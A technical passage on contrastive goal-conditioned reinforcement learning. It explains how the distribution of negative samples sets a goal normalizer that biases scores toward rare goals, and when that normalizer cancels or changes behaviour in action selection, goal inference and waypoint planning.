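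Uniform sampling requires a goal space that engineers can list or measure. If goals are positions on a floor of area $V$, the density of the negatives is $1/V$ and the score is $\log p(g \mid s,a) + \log V$. The score also depends on which coordinates are sampled uniformly. For a robot arm with two joints, sampling the joint angles uniformly produces hand positions that cluster near the arm's full stretch. The score is then a log-density over joint angles, which can rank two hand positions differently than a log-density over positions would.

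Uniform sampling fails when goals are camera images, because almost every possible grid of 64 by 64 pixels is noise, and a critic can reject noise without learning anything about which real scenes an agent can reach. Eysenbach and colleagues tried something similar with embeddings, drawing a fraction of the goal embeddings from a fixed random distribution, and found no consistent improvement. If the random embeddings seldom resemble those of real goals, the formula also predicts no change in the ranking of real goals. Using them as a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the negatives multiplies $q(g)$ by $1-\varepsilon$ for every real goal, which shifts all their scores equally.

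### States drawn evenly from the buffer

"A random state from the buffer" can mean a state from the future of a randomly chosen anchor, as in in-batch sampling, or any stored state picked with equal probability. The two distributions differ because a state early in an episode has few anchors before it.

Number the states of an episode from 1 and draw anchors evenly along it. The state at step $j$ can follow any anchor from step 1 to step $j-1$. Adding up the geometric probabilities of the required delays gives its weight among future states, relative to an even draw:

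$$\sum_{i=1}^{j-1}(1-\gamma)\gamma^{\,j-i-1} = 1-\gamma^{\,j-1}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the weight is 0 for the first state, 0.01 for the second, 0.096 for the eleventh and 0.63 for the 101st. The end of the episode has the opposite bias, because the standard method samples each anchor's future state only from the rest of the episode and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Anchors near the end have few states after them, so the last state is sampled often. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the last state appears about 5.2 times as often among the sampled future states as it would in a uniform draw.

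These weights enter the normalizer directly. Compared with sampling evenly from the buffer, in-batch negatives raise the score of a state that occurs only at step 11 by 2.35 and lower the score of a state that occurs only at the end by 1.65. The gap between the two scores therefore changes by 4, which changes the implied odds by a factor of about 55. The choice of negatives has a much smaller effect on the scores of states that the agent visits throughout the episode.

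Both distributions appear in *C-Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2020), an earlier method that trains a classifier to tell future states from random ones. The text defines the negative distribution as the average of the discounted future over all anchors, but the printed algorithm draws evenly from all stored states except the first of each trajectory. The difference doesn't affect the choice of actions, because for a fixed goal either distribution has the same value for every action. But *C-Learning* also recovers the density of future states by multiplying the classifier's odds by the negative distribution. For the state at step 11, drawing negatives as in the printed algorithm but multiplying by the distribution defined in the text would give about a tenth of the true density.

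In *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding*, Zheng, Salakhutdinov and Eysenbach (2023) made this conversion in a small grid world where they could compute the true occupancies. They trained several critics on 100,000 transitions collected with a random policy, then multiplied each estimated ratio by the observed frequency of the state. Their own method learns partly from its predictions one step ahead (temporal-difference learning). When they varied the dataset size in another test, it needed about 6,500 transitions to match the error of the ordinary contrastive critic with 10 million.

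So a critic's ratios can be turned back into usable probabilities, at least in a small world with known frequencies. But the test is a weak check on rare goals because it measured average absolute error. Estimating an occupancy of 0.0001 as 0.001 is an absolute error of only 0.0009, but it puts the score off by 2.3.

### Commanded goals

Engineers can also draw negatives from the goals they command the agent to reach, which may be very different from the states it visits. Suppose they command the hallway in 10% of episodes, the side room in 40% and the vault in 50%. For anchor A, the hallway then scores 2.17, the side room −1.39 and the vault −3.22. The vault had the highest score under replay negatives but now has the lowest, because it makes up 50% of the negatives instead of 1%.

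The temporal-difference version of C-learning works this way, in the form given by Eysenbach and colleagues. It draws a goal from the distribution of commanded goals, $q_{\text{cmd}}(g)$, and uses it twice. The goal counts as a negative for the anchor. It also counts as a partial positive, with a weight based on the critic's score for the same goal one step later. The only other positive is the state that actually came next, $s'$. At the optimum of the binary loss, $e^f$ equals the total weight of positives divided by that of negatives:

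$$e^{f(s,a,g)} = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,p(s'=g \mid s,a) + \gamma\,q_{\text{cmd}}(g)\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{f(s',a',g)}\big]}{q_{\text{cmd}}(g)}.$$

Repeatedly substituting the equation into itself sums the probabilities of being at $g$ after one step, two steps and so on, each with its geometric weight, and gives $p(g \mid s,a)/q_{\text{cmd}}(g)$. The normalizer has the usual form, except that it uses how often $g$ is commanded instead of how often it is visited. Because the next action $a'$ comes from the current policy pursuing $g$, the occupancy describes that policy rather than the mixture of past behaviour in the buffer.

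Eysenbach and colleagues added this loss to their ordinary contrastive loss, and the sum was consistently among their best methods. One loss initially takes its negatives from commanded goals and the other from the replay marginal. The published derivation merges the two sets and draws all the negatives from the commanded goals, which keeps the optimum at $\log p(g \mid s,a) - \log q_{\text{cmd}}(g)$. With two different distributions, the optimum would generally not split into a log-occupancy and a term that depends only on the goal.

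They also tried pairing every anchor in the batch with every randomly drawn goal, and performance fell. They suspect the gradients became imbalanced because some goals appeared as negatives but not as positives. In ordinary in-batch sampling, every negative is another anchor's positive, so training also pulls its embedding towards that anchor.

### Mixtures and missing goals

If a fraction $\alpha$ of the negatives comes from the replay marginal and the rest from a second distribution $u(g)$, the score subtracts the logarithm of the blend:

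$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log p(g \mid s,a) - \log\big(\alpha\,p(g) + (1-\alpha)\,u(g)\big).$$

With half replay and half uniform negatives, anchor A scores 0.36 for the hallway, −0.75 for the side room and −2.15 for the vault. These scores differ from the midpoints of A's scores under the two pure schemes, which for the vault would be −1.06. When a goal is rare in the buffer, nearly all the negatives that show it come from the uniform half, so its normalizer is close to the uniform one. Even a small uniform share limits how large any normalizer can get. With 10% uniform negatives, no goal in the building can have a normalizer above $\log 30$, or 3.4, however rarely the agent visits it.

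Mixtures also help ensure that the negative distribution is nonzero wherever the positive distribution is. The derivation depends on this condition, which Li and colleagues state formally. Without it, the ratio $p(g \mid s,a)/q(g)$ is undefined for some reachable goal, and that goal's score has no finite optimum.

In-batch negatives satisfy the condition, since every goal that is a positive for some anchor also appears in the average over anchors. Uniform negatives satisfy it if the goal space is complete. Commanded goals often don't, because an agent passes through many states that nobody would command. Meeting the condition may still not be enough, because a training run that draws 10 million negatives has about a 90% chance of never drawing a goal whose $q(g)$ is one in 100 million.

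Huang and colleagues had to deal with this condition because their negatives come from non-expert demonstrations, which record bad outcomes such as an agent ending up in lava. These demonstrations may never reach the real goal, so the goal's frequency among the negatives could be zero. They note that mixing in random states from the whole dataset always fixes this. Suppose the goal makes up 5% of that dataset and never appears in the non-expert data. If 10% of the negatives come from the whole dataset, the goal's normalizer is 5.3, and if 1% do, it is 7.6. The mixing rate therefore sets how high the goal scores relative to the lava, though it doesn't affect the choice of actions for that goal.

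The paper's method beat standard contrastive training in all three of its navigation tasks. But the comparison changed where the positives came from, so it can't show whether non-expert negatives help.

### Negatives from the anchor's own trajectory

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets inside a walled maze. In *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained critics on recorded Sokoban solutions, with positives from the same solution and negatives from other solutions. Each solution had its own random wall layout, so the critics could tell positives from negatives just by comparing walls, and they reached nearly perfect accuracy almost at once. The embeddings of positions from each solution collapsed into a tight cluster, and the distance between two embeddings barely reflected how many moves separated the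 positions.

The support condition explains this. If every maze appears in only one trajectory and all the negatives come from other trajectories, no negative shares the anchor's maze. The critic can then minimize the loss while giving a high score to every pair of positions within a maze, whether they are one move apart or fifty.

Even a true draw from the replay marginal would help very little. Write $c$ for the context, meaning whatever stays fixed throughout a trajectory, such as the walls. For a goal in the anchor's maze, the score with replay negatives splits into two parts:

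$$f^*(s,g) = \log\frac{p(g \mid s)}{p(g \mid c)} - \log p(c).$$

These critics compare states with states, so there is no action here. Ziarko and colleagues used 100,000 Sokoban trajectories. If each had its own maze, $-\log p(c)$ would be $\log 100{,}000$, or 11.5, for every maze $c$. With their batches of 512, the InfoNCE estimate of mutual information can't exceed $\log 512$, or 6.2. Matching the walls is therefore enough to reach the maximum, which leaves almost no training signal for learning about time.

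Their remedy is to draw negatives from the same context. In the idealised version, $q$ becomes $p(g \mid c)$, the $-\log p(c)$ term disappears, and the score measures only how much more likely the goal is from this state than from the maze in general. Within one maze, the replay formula and the new one rank goals identically, so in theory the improvement comes from what a real network learns with limited data, not from a different optimal ranking.

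In practice, the critic receives no labels for which features are context. Instead, Ziarko and colleagues take several pairs from each trajectory in the batch, so that some in-batch negatives come from the anchor's own trajectory. With two pairs per trajectory in a batch of 512, one of each anchor's 511 negatives does. Each of the other 510 would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of coming from the anchor's maze, even if training drew them from all trajectories. For goals in that maze, the same-trajectory negative therefore outweighs the other 510 combined by about 200 to 1.

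The change improved results on puzzles with fixed contexts and on some without. On the Rubik's Cube, where the critic guided the solver one move at a time without any search, the average solution length fell from 1,830 moves to 449. On recordings of a simulated robot hand, the rank correlation between the critic's distances and the true order of events rose from 0.5–0.8, depending on the task, to above 0.9. Both tests compare states for one fixed goal, so they can't show whether scores for different goals became more comparable. There is reason to doubt this, because Ziarko and colleagues mostly used the backward loss, which leaves a free offset for every goal whatever the negatives are.

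Their ablation compared several ways of adding same-trajectory negatives. Sampling two pairs per trajectory improved performance in every environment they tested. Sampling more than two hurt performance only slightly in Sokoban but badly in many of the other environments. They also tried keeping the ordinary batch and giving each anchor one extra negative from its own trajectory: a random state, the first state or the last. (Every Rubik's Cube trajectory ends in the same solved state, so there they replaced the last state with a random one further from the solution.) These variants did poorly. Rescaling the scores of the extra negatives closed the gap for cubes scrambled with 10 moves, but not for those scrambled with 15 or 20. In Sokoban, only sampling multiple pairs per trajectory worked consistently.

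Ziarko and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to extra negatives having no anchor of their own. With nothing to pull an extra negative back, training can push its embedding arbitrarily far away. Eysenbach and colleagues suspected the same imbalance in their combined loss. Neither group tested this explanation directly, but both saw performance fall when some goals served only as negatives. Two sampling schemes with similar $q(g)$ can therefore train very different critics.

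Using only same-trajectory negatives also made performance worse. Ziarko and colleagues give no reason, but the formula suggests one. In Sokoban, the goal shows which maze it belongs to, so $p(g \mid c)$ depends only on the goal and cancels when an agent compares states for one goal. On the Rubik's Cube, the negatives depend on which trajectories pass through the anchor state, so the distribution becomes $q(g \mid s)$, which does not cancel. Suppose a goal makes up 20% of the future from state A and 20% of all future states in the trajectories through A, while both figures are 10% for state B. Under the binary loss, both states score 0, even though the agent is twice as likely to reach the goal from A.

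## Why rarely visited goals receive high scores

When negatives come from the rest of the batch, rare goals tend to score high for two reasons. The score measures how often a goal follows a given anchor relative to how often it occurs overall, so a rarer goal can score higher. This effect would remain even if the scores were estimated perfectly, so more data doesn't reduce it. The network also has few examples of rare goals to learn from, which makes their scores unreliable, and the highest of many unreliable scores is usually too high. More data can reduce this error.

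### A gain over the base rate

With replay negatives, the optimal score is the PMI of anchor and goal, plus a shift that is the same for every goal. A PMI of 2.3 means the anchor makes the goal ten times as likely as usual. This is why the vault outscored the hallway from anchor A, even though the hallway's occupancy was 44 times as high.

Human judgements about text show how large this effect can get. In one dataset used by Woodrow and Piech, people saw a word and gave the first word it brought to mind. For "shove", 94% said "push", which made up 0.05% of all answers, so the PMI is 7.54. In another dataset, 92% of annotators labelled a pair of sentences as a contradiction. That label made up 19.9% of all labels, so the PMI is 1.53. The scores differ by 6 even though the two conditional probabilities are almost equal.

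Woodrow and Piech also tested how well base rates alone predict the PMI ranking. The rank correlation was 0.86 for the word associations, which had 10,469 possible answers, 0.77 for a set of 28 emotion labels, and −0.03 for the contradiction data, which had only three labels. Base rates dominate the ranking when they vary more than the conditional probabilities do. This could easily happen in a replay buffer where some states are thousands of times as common as others.

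However, a rare goal scores high only from the few anchors that lead to it, and it scores below zero from most others. The replay marginal $p(g)$ is the average of $p(g \mid s,a)$ over anchors, so the ratio $p(g \mid s,a)/p(g)$ averages exactly 1 for every goal, rare or common. At most one anchor in 100 can therefore have a ratio of 100 or more, which is a score of at least 4.6.

### How high a score can go

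In a world with separate, countable states, an occupancy can't exceed 1. This puts a ceiling on the score of each goal:

$$f^*(s,a,g) \le -\log p(g).$$

If the agent is certain to reach a goal at the next step and stay there, the score is 0.11 for a goal with a frequency of 0.90 and 4.61 for a goal with a frequency of 0.01. No action can raise the common goal's score above 0.11, so it would never meet a success threshold of 1. The rare goal would meet that threshold at an occupancy of only 0.027.

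The maximum score is lower for states where the agent doesn't stay. At a discount factor of 0.99, a state that the agent passes through only once has an occupancy of at most 0.01. If its frequency is 0.0001, its score can't exceed $\log 100$, or 4.6. A state with the same frequency where the agent could stay would have a maximum score of 9.2.

In a continuous world $p(g \mid s,a)$ is a density, which can exceed 1, so $-\log p(g)$ is no longer a ceiling. For an agent that settles around its goal, the return density $p(g \mid g)$ takes the place of the 1. This is the density at $g$ of the later positions of an agent that starts there. The ceiling becomes

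$$f^*(s,a,g) \le \log \frac{p(g \mid g)}{p(g)}.$$

For example, a robot's stored positions might evenly cover a floor of 10 by 10 metres, with a density of 0.01 per square metre. Where the robot can hold its position to within a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each direction, its return density is 15.9 per square metre and the ceiling is 7.4. On a slippery patch where the standard deviation is 50 centimetres, the ceiling is 4.2. The two spots are equally rare in the buffer, but the one where the robot can stop more precisely gets the higher score.

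Measuring the floor in centimetres would raise $-\log p(g)$ from 4.6 to 13.8 but leave the score unchanged, because both densities shrink by the same factor. Myers and colleagues split the score into a learned function of the goal and a distance. The function of the goal contains this whole ceiling, apart from a constant, and the distance accounts only for how much the score drops when the goal is further away.

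### One visit in a million

These ceilings assume that the network learns the true probabilities. A finite buffer provides only counts, which are least reliable for rare goals.

Suppose a buffer of a million transitions contains a certain state once, one step after its anchor. The geometric draw picks a delay of one step with probability 0.01, so the estimated occupancy is 0.01. The state's estimated frequency is about one in a million. The empirical log-ratio is therefore close to

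$$\log(0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000) = 9.2.$$

An anchor 50 steps before the state gets a score of 8.7. These scores depend almost entirely on the delay and the size of the buffer. If the agent collects another million transitions without returning to the state, the score of 9.2 rises to 9.9.

The true score may be much lower. If the agent takes that step from the anchor only 1% of the time and then moves on, the true occupancy is 0.0001. With a true goal frequency of one in a million, the correct score is 4.6. If the agent hadn't happened to take the step, the estimate would have been minus infinity. The estimate can therefore be too high or too low, but searching for the highest-scoring goals selects the overestimates.

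When states are camera images, nearly every stored state occurs only once. A network that memorised the buffer would score almost every next state at about 9.2, whether the step was routine or a fluke. The scores are therefore useful only if the network treats similar states alike.

Fan (2026), in *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings*, derives how the error in estimated PMI shrinks as counts grow. For two words that occur together much less often than they occur separately, the variance of the estimate is about one divided by the number of joint occurrences. The standard error is therefore about 0.1 with 100 joint occurrences and about 0.5 with four. Fan excluded the rarest words when checking this formula in simulations, because their joint counts were too small for it to hold.

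The formula also assumes independent samples, which a replay buffer doesn't provide. A robot that rests at a goal for 500 steps stores 500 states from a single visit, so they are weak evidence of how often another attempt would succeed.

Even goals with many entries get little training. A goal with a frequency of 0.0001 has about 100 entries in a buffer of a million, but it appears in only about one in 39 batches of 256, or one in five batches of 2,048. A given stored anchor is paired with this goal as a negative far less often, about once in 153,000 batches of 256.

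Infrequent training alone doesn't raise a goal's score, because each time the goal appears it comes with one positive and 255 negatives, the same as any other goal. Between appearances, updates on other goals can move the rare goal's scores up or down, and these shifts can go uncorrected for dozens of batches.

### The same bias in word statistics

Linguists encountered this problem long before anyone trained robots this way. In *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015) call PMI's bias towards rare words its "Achilles' heel". A rare word that occurs even once near a target word often gets a high PMI with it. The words with the highest PMI for a target are therefore often extremely rare ones, which don't necessarily appear near other words of similar meaning.

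In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) tried using PMI to find which words or phrases each unit of a text-processing network responds to. Because of this bias, PMI always gave higher scores to long phrases, even for units in early layers, which process too little text at once to detect them. A long phrase is so rare that dividing by its frequency gives it a high score whether or not the unit responds to it. The researchers dropped PMI and measured each unit's response directly.

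*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov et al., 2013) found that word2vec worked well when negatives were sampled in proportion to word frequency raised to the 3/4 power. This also reduces the bias toward rare words. For two words with frequencies of one in a hundred and one in a million, the gap between their normalizers shrinks from 9.2 to 6.9.

Levy and colleagues measured the effect of this smoothing by training on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and comparing the best results with and without it on eight tests of word similarity and analogy. In explicit tables of PMI, with negative values set to zero, smoothing added between 0 and 9.2 points, or 3.1 on average. For word2vec it added between 0 and 1.4 points, or 0.3 on average. On the one test built around rare words, smoothing added 3.5 points for the tables and none for word2vec.

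The bias does much more damage in tables of counts than in trained embeddings. These tests measure how useful the vectors are for comparing words, so they can't show how far word2vec's scores for rare words are from the true PMI.

Another remedy adds a small constant to the count of every possible pair. *Dirichlet-Smoothed Word Embeddings for Low-Resource Settings* (2020) explains that this pulls PMI towards zero, more strongly for rare words. For example, in a corpus of a million pairs with 1,000 possible words on each side, adding 0.01 to every count lowers the PMI of two words that each occur once, together, from 13.8 to 9.0. The PMI of two words that each occur 1,000 times, always together, stays at 6.9.

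The added constant matters less as counts grow, so it corrects estimation error but does not change the exact effect. The 3/4 power would change the target even with unlimited data. A method that works in a small experiment may therefore be reducing noise without making goals more comparable.

### What a network does with rare goals

Levy and colleagues suspect that two features of word2vec's training explain why it suffers less from the bias. The first is the logistic function, which flattens out at high scores. With one negative per positive, raising a positive pair's score from 0 to 5 reduces its penalty by 0.69. Raising it from 5 to 9.2, the score of the single visit, reduces the penalty by less than 0.01 more. Training therefore raises the score very slowly beyond 5 and may well end before it reaches 9.2.

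The second factor is the weight the loss gives each pair. Levy and Goldberg showed that this weight depends on how often the pair occurs as a positive and how often it is expected as a negative. If the embeddings are too short to fit every score exactly, training fits the frequent pairs and leaves larger errors on the rare ones. In their experiments with one negative per positive, the loss was 29% away from its optimum with 500-entry vectors and 7% away with 1,000-entry vectors.

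A little direct evidence suggests that trained scores vary less than they should. Fan trained word2vec on about a million words and found that the scores rose by only 0.71 for each unit of PMI, with a standard error of 0.13. That would shrink the advantage of rare words by more than a quarter. But the estimate comes from 21 word pairs, and a robot's critic may not behave the same way.

A goal encoder also differs from word2vec in how it produces embeddings. Word2vec stores a separate vector for each word, so any similarity between the vectors for "drawer" and "drawers" must come from training. A goal encoder computes its embedding from the state itself, so goals that look alike get similar embeddings.

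Visual similarity between rare and common states can offset the bias. If a drawer is usually closed and very rarely open by a centimetre, the two states look nearly the same. The encoder will probably give them almost the same embedding, so the rare state gets the common state's low normalizer and scores well below its true PMI.

Generalization can also make the problem worse. Suppose a red lamp is on only in one seldom-visited room. The encoder may learn from a handful of examples to associate red light with a high normalizer, then apply this to every red-lit scene, including ones the agent has never reached. Which effect is stronger depends on whether rare goals look like common ones, so the same loss could lead to scores for rare goals that are too low in one environment and too high in another.

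### The opposite complaint about popular items

Recommender-system engineers describe the same term as a penalty on popular items. Their models often have the same structure as a contrastive critic, with one encoder for the user, another for the item, an inner product for the score and the rest of the batch as negatives. Khrylchenko, Baikalov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Correcting the LogQ Correction* that popular items appear so often as negatives that training may penalise them too much, which can make the model rank them too low.

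If one song accounts for 1% of all plays and another for 0.01%, the popular song's score is lowered by 4.6 relative to the other's. A listener would have to be 100 times as likely to play the popular song for the two scores to be equal. This is an error in a system that has to predict what the listener will play next, so engineers correct for it during training. Dividing by a base rate explains both why linguists complained that rare words score too high and why recommender engineers complained that popular items score too low.

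### When dividing by the base rate is right

Whether to divide by the goal's base rate depends on what the score is for. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that a critic shows both how likely a future state is and how different actions change that likelihood. Dividing by the base rate is appropriate when the score is meant to measure the change.

A cleaning robot might spend 60% of its time at its charging dock and 1% in the attic. After it calls the lift, occupancy is 0.55 for the dock and 0.30 for the attic, so the robot is still more likely to be at the dock. But calling the lift has made the attic 30 times as likely and the dock slightly less likely. The attic scores 3.4 and the dock −0.1, which is the right order if the score is meant to measure the effect of calling the lift.

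Bayes' rule gives another reason to divide:

$$\frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)} = \frac{p(s,a \mid g)}{p(s,a)}.$$

The right-hand side measures how much more often this anchor occurs before $g$ than it does overall. For an observer who sees a robot call the lift and wants to guess where it will end up, the score measures how strongly the call supports each destination. Ranking destinations by this score would be correct if they were all equally likely beforehand. Otherwise, the observer would have to add the logarithm of each destination's prior probability to its score. If the prior is the destination's frequency in the buffer, this added term exactly cancels the goal normalizer.

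Woodrow and Piech use PMI to reward this kind of specificity. An expert teacher wrote short summaries of what 100 programming students understood, and the researchers compared each one with a generic summary that could apply to anybody. A generic summary doesn't make any particular program more likely than usual, so its PMI should be near zero. Their method scored the expert's summary higher in 88% of comparisons using code the teacher had seen, and in 73.5% using code the student wrote later. Each comparison used the same program for both summaries, so the program's base rate cancelled. The result therefore supports rewarding specific summaries but doesn't test dividing by the base rate.

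For a goal-reaching agent the defence has a further weakness, because the replay marginal is an average over all anchors in the buffer. It isn't what would have happened if the agent had done something else in the same state. Let $p(g \mid s)$ be the occupancy of $g$ averaged over the actions that the buffer records in state $s$. The score then splits into two parts:

$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log\frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g \mid s)} + \log\frac{p(g \mid s)}{p(g)}.$$

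Only the first part depends on the action. If the robot is already at the attic door and its occupancy for the attic is 0.5 whatever it does, the first part is 0 and the second is $\log 50$, or 3.9. Flashing a light while at the door would score 3.9 for the attic without helping the robot get there.

Even $p(g \mid s,a)$ can mislead, because the recorded actions came from policies that were pursuing particular goals. If the robot habitually flashes its light when heading for the attic, it will often reach the attic after a flash. The critic will then score flashing above other actions for that goal, although the robot gets there because of what it does afterwards. Dividing by a base rate can't remove this error, since it is already in $p(g \mid s,a)$.

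## When the goal normalizer cancels and when it changes behaviour

When a user sends a robot to the attic, the robot only has to compare ways of getting there. Every action's score for the attic contains the same normalizer, so the normalizer doesn't affect which action the robot chooses. It can change behaviour when a system compares scores for different goals (such as the attic and the charging dock), exponentiates scores, or adds them up over episodes of different lengths.

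### Actions for a fixed goal

For one state and one goal, $-\log q(g)$ does not depend on the action, so the best action is the same with or without it:

$$\arg\max_a \big[\log p(g \mid s,a) - \log q(g)\big] = \arg\max_a\, p(g \mid s,a).$$

In the paper that introduced the standard recipe, Eysenbach and colleagues likewise write that the constant "can be ignored when selecting actions". In *C-Learning*, Eysenbach and colleagues had already said the same of their classifier.

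Many agents choose actions at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{f/\alpha}$, where the temperature $\alpha$ controls how random the choice is. The factor $q(g)^{-1/\alpha}$ then appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels:

$$\pi(a \mid s,g) = \frac{\big[p(g \mid s,a)/q(g)\big]^{1/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'}\big[p(g \mid s,a')/q(g)\big]^{1/\alpha}} = \frac{p(g \mid s,a)^{1/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'}p(g \mid s,a')^{1/\alpha}}.$$

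At $\alpha = 1$, an action with twice the occupancy is twice as likely to be chosen, whether the goal is the hallway or the vault. The result also applies to agents that maximise the score plus $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy (a measure of its randomness), because this softmax is their optimal policy.

Training a policy network involves many goals at once, which might seem to bring the normalizer back. The actor loss of Eysenbach and colleagues averages the score over states and goals drawn from the buffer. That draw does not depend on the policy's parameters $\theta$, so

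$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(g \mid s,a) - \log q(g)\big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(g \mid s,a)\big].$$

Their implementation samples an action from the policy and uses the gradient of the score with respect to that action. The normalizer's gradient is zero for every sample, so it can't bias the network towards rare goals, even when the network is too small to perform well on all goals. Some other algorithms multiply the score by the gradient of the action's log-probability. There, the normalizer cancels only on average, and it adds noise unless the algorithm subtracts a baseline.

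All three proofs assume that the critic adds exactly the same offset to every action. An inner-product critic can do this by giving all anchor embeddings the same value in one entry. If this entry differs by 2% between two actions, the error for a goal with a normalizer of 9.2 is 0.18, enough to hide a 20% difference in occupancy. For the hallway, with a normalizer of 0.11, the error is only 0.002. Imperfect cancellation could therefore be one cause of misranked actions, and it would affect rare goals most.

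Zhang and colleagues conclude from the optimum of the forward loss that the critic gives valid relative Q-values, but this holds for two actions only if their anchor offsets are equal.

### Choosing a goal or inferring one

A robot that may recharge at either of two docks shouldn't simply head for the one with the higher score. As with the bin and the shelf, the rarer goal can score higher even though it is harder to reach. This happens whenever its occupancy is lower than the other goal's by a smaller factor than its frequency is.

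Inferring another agent's goal is the same problem in reverse. Wantlin and colleagues model a demonstrator whose trajectory $\tau$ is more likely the more reward it collects for the goal, which gives

$$p(g \mid \tau) \propto p(g)\,\frac{\exp\big(\sum_t r_g(s_t,a_t)\big)}{Z_g}.$$

The partition function $Z_g$ sums the exponentiated rewards of all possible trajectories, each weighted by its probability under the environment's dynamics. It is large for easy goals, so a demonstration that collects reward for an easy goal is weak evidence that the demonstrator wanted that goal.

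Wantlin and colleagues show what goes wrong without $Z_g$ using a world with two states, a start and an exit. At the start, the action "stay" keeps the agent there, and "go" moves it to the exit half the time. The agent can never leave the exit. If $\gamma$ is below 2/3, a demonstrator that always chooses "go" still spends more of its discounted time at the start than at the exit. Forward-backward representations, an earlier imitation method, infer a reward from how often the demonstrator visits each state. This method therefore gives the start a higher reward, and the imitating agent chooses "stay".

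Contrastive scores can fail in the same world. Suppose $\gamma = 0.5$ and the agents that filled the buffer chose "stay" and "go" equally often. After "go", the occupancy is 0.6 for the exit and 0.4 for the start. After "stay", it is 0.2 and 0.8. With replay negatives, the scores after "go" depend on how many of the buffer's anchors are at the exit:

| Share of anchors at the exit | Score of the exit after "go" | Score of the start after "go" |
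|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27 | −0.30 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.51 |

The action and the environment are the same in both rows, but the inferred goal switches. Longer episodes would be enough to cause this, because agents that reach the exit stay there.

Removing the normalizer does not always solve the problem. If "go" worked only one time in ten, the start would have the higher occupancy after either action. The relevant comparison is between actions for the same goal. A softmax policy with $\alpha = 1$ would choose "go" with probability $0.6/(0.6+0.2) = 0.75$ if its goal were the exit and $0.4/(0.4+0.8) = 0.33$ if its goal were the start. Seeing "go" therefore favours the exit by a factor of 2.25, regardless of the share of anchors at the exit. For a longer demonstration, an observer can multiply these probabilities over the steps. Adding raw scores instead would count the normalizer at every step,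 so over 50 steps a goal with a frequency of 1% would gain 115 points on a goal with a frequency of 10%.

Wantlin and colleagues train a separate network to infer the goal from a trajectory, rather than ranking goals by contrastive scores. They generate its training data by drawing goals and running their own policy towards each one, so the samples themselves reflect $Z_g$. On simulated robots, this new method imitated demonstrators better than forward-backward representations did, but goal inference explains only part of the gap. When both methods took the demonstration's last state as the goal, forward-backward representations still reached only a small fraction of the new method's score. Forward-backward representations improved when given the goal that the new method had inferred, which suggests that better inference also helped.

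### One threshold for all goals

A fixed success threshold is stricter for common goals than for rare ones. To score at least $\varepsilon$, an agent needs an occupancy proportional to the goal's frequency among the negatives:

$$p(g \mid s,a) \ge e^{\varepsilon}\,q(g).$$

C-Slerp, the method in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, uses such a threshold to choose waypoints. It plans a chain of waypoints and gives the policy the furthest one whose score meets a fixed threshold, or the nearest one if none does. The critic for this step uses the backward loss, which leaves a free offset for each goal. If two waypoints' offsets differ by 1, one needs 2.7 times as much occupancy as the other to meet the threshold. The paper's own formula includes a goal-dependent term, which the paper correctly notes doesn't affect the choice of actions, but the term can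 affect the choice of waypoint because that choice compares goals.

On an eight-cube stacking task and a large maze, the rule beat every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always pursuing the first or the third waypoint. An uneven threshold may do little damage here because the system replans at regular intervals, so a bad choice doesn't last long. The comparison didn't include a threshold adjusted for each goal, so we can't tell from it how much the unevenness reduces performance.

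### Waypoints and the missing frequency

A good waypoint $w$ is easy to reach from the current state $s$ and makes the final goal $g$ easy to reach. If the agent travels from $s$ to $w$ and then from $w$ to $g$, with a geometric delay for each leg, the probability of a waypoint is proportional to $p(w \mid s)\,p(g \mid w)$. Substituting the optimal scores gives

$$p(w \mid s)\,p(g \mid w) \propto q(w)\,\exp\big(f(s,w) + f(w,g)\big).$$

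The factor $q(g)$ is the same for all waypoints, so it is absorbed into the constant of proportionality. The factor $q(w)$ remains because the waypoint is the goal of the first leg. A planner that maximises the sum of the two scores omits this factor and favours rare waypoints.

For example, a robot in a lobby can reach an archive through a stairwell or a service lift. From the lobby, its occupancy is 0.10 for the stairwell and 0.004 for the lift. The archive is equally easy to reach from either, so the stairwell is the better waypoint by a factor of 25. But if the stairwell makes up 5% of the negatives and the lift 0.1%, their scores from the lobby are 0.69 and 1.39, and the sum favours the lift.

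*C-Planning* (Zhang, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) restores the missing factor through sampling. The agent draws candidate waypoints from the replay buffer, adds the two scores for each, and picks one with a softmax over the sums. The stairwell appears among the candidates 50 times as often as the lift, and each appearance gets half the weight, which gives the correct factor of 25. Lemma 3 in the paper gives the formula for these importance weights, which correct for drawing candidates from the buffer rather than from the ideal waypoint distribution.

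Choosing the highest-scoring candidate instead of using the softmax would undo the correction. If no other candidate scored higher, the lift would be chosen whenever it appeared. It would appear in 3% of batches of 32 candidates and 63% of batches of 1,000, so searching more candidates would give worse plans.

Eysenbach, Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Inference via Interpolation*, supply $q(w)$ by assumption instead. Their score is minus half the squared distance between a predicted embedding and the goal's embedding, and they assume that the embeddings of all states together follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the origin. The waypoint's embedding then also follows a Gaussian, with a mean they can compute directly. Suppose embeddings are single numbers with a variance of 1, the start is at 1, the goal is at 3, and the learned prediction leaves embeddings unchanged. The sum of the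 two scores peaks at the midpoint, 2, while the mean from their Theorem 4.1 is 1.6. The Gaussian pulls the waypoint towards the origin, where visited states are densest. (Multiplying the exponentiated scores by the Gaussian alone would give 1.33. The theorem also rescales each predicted distribution so that it sums to 1.)

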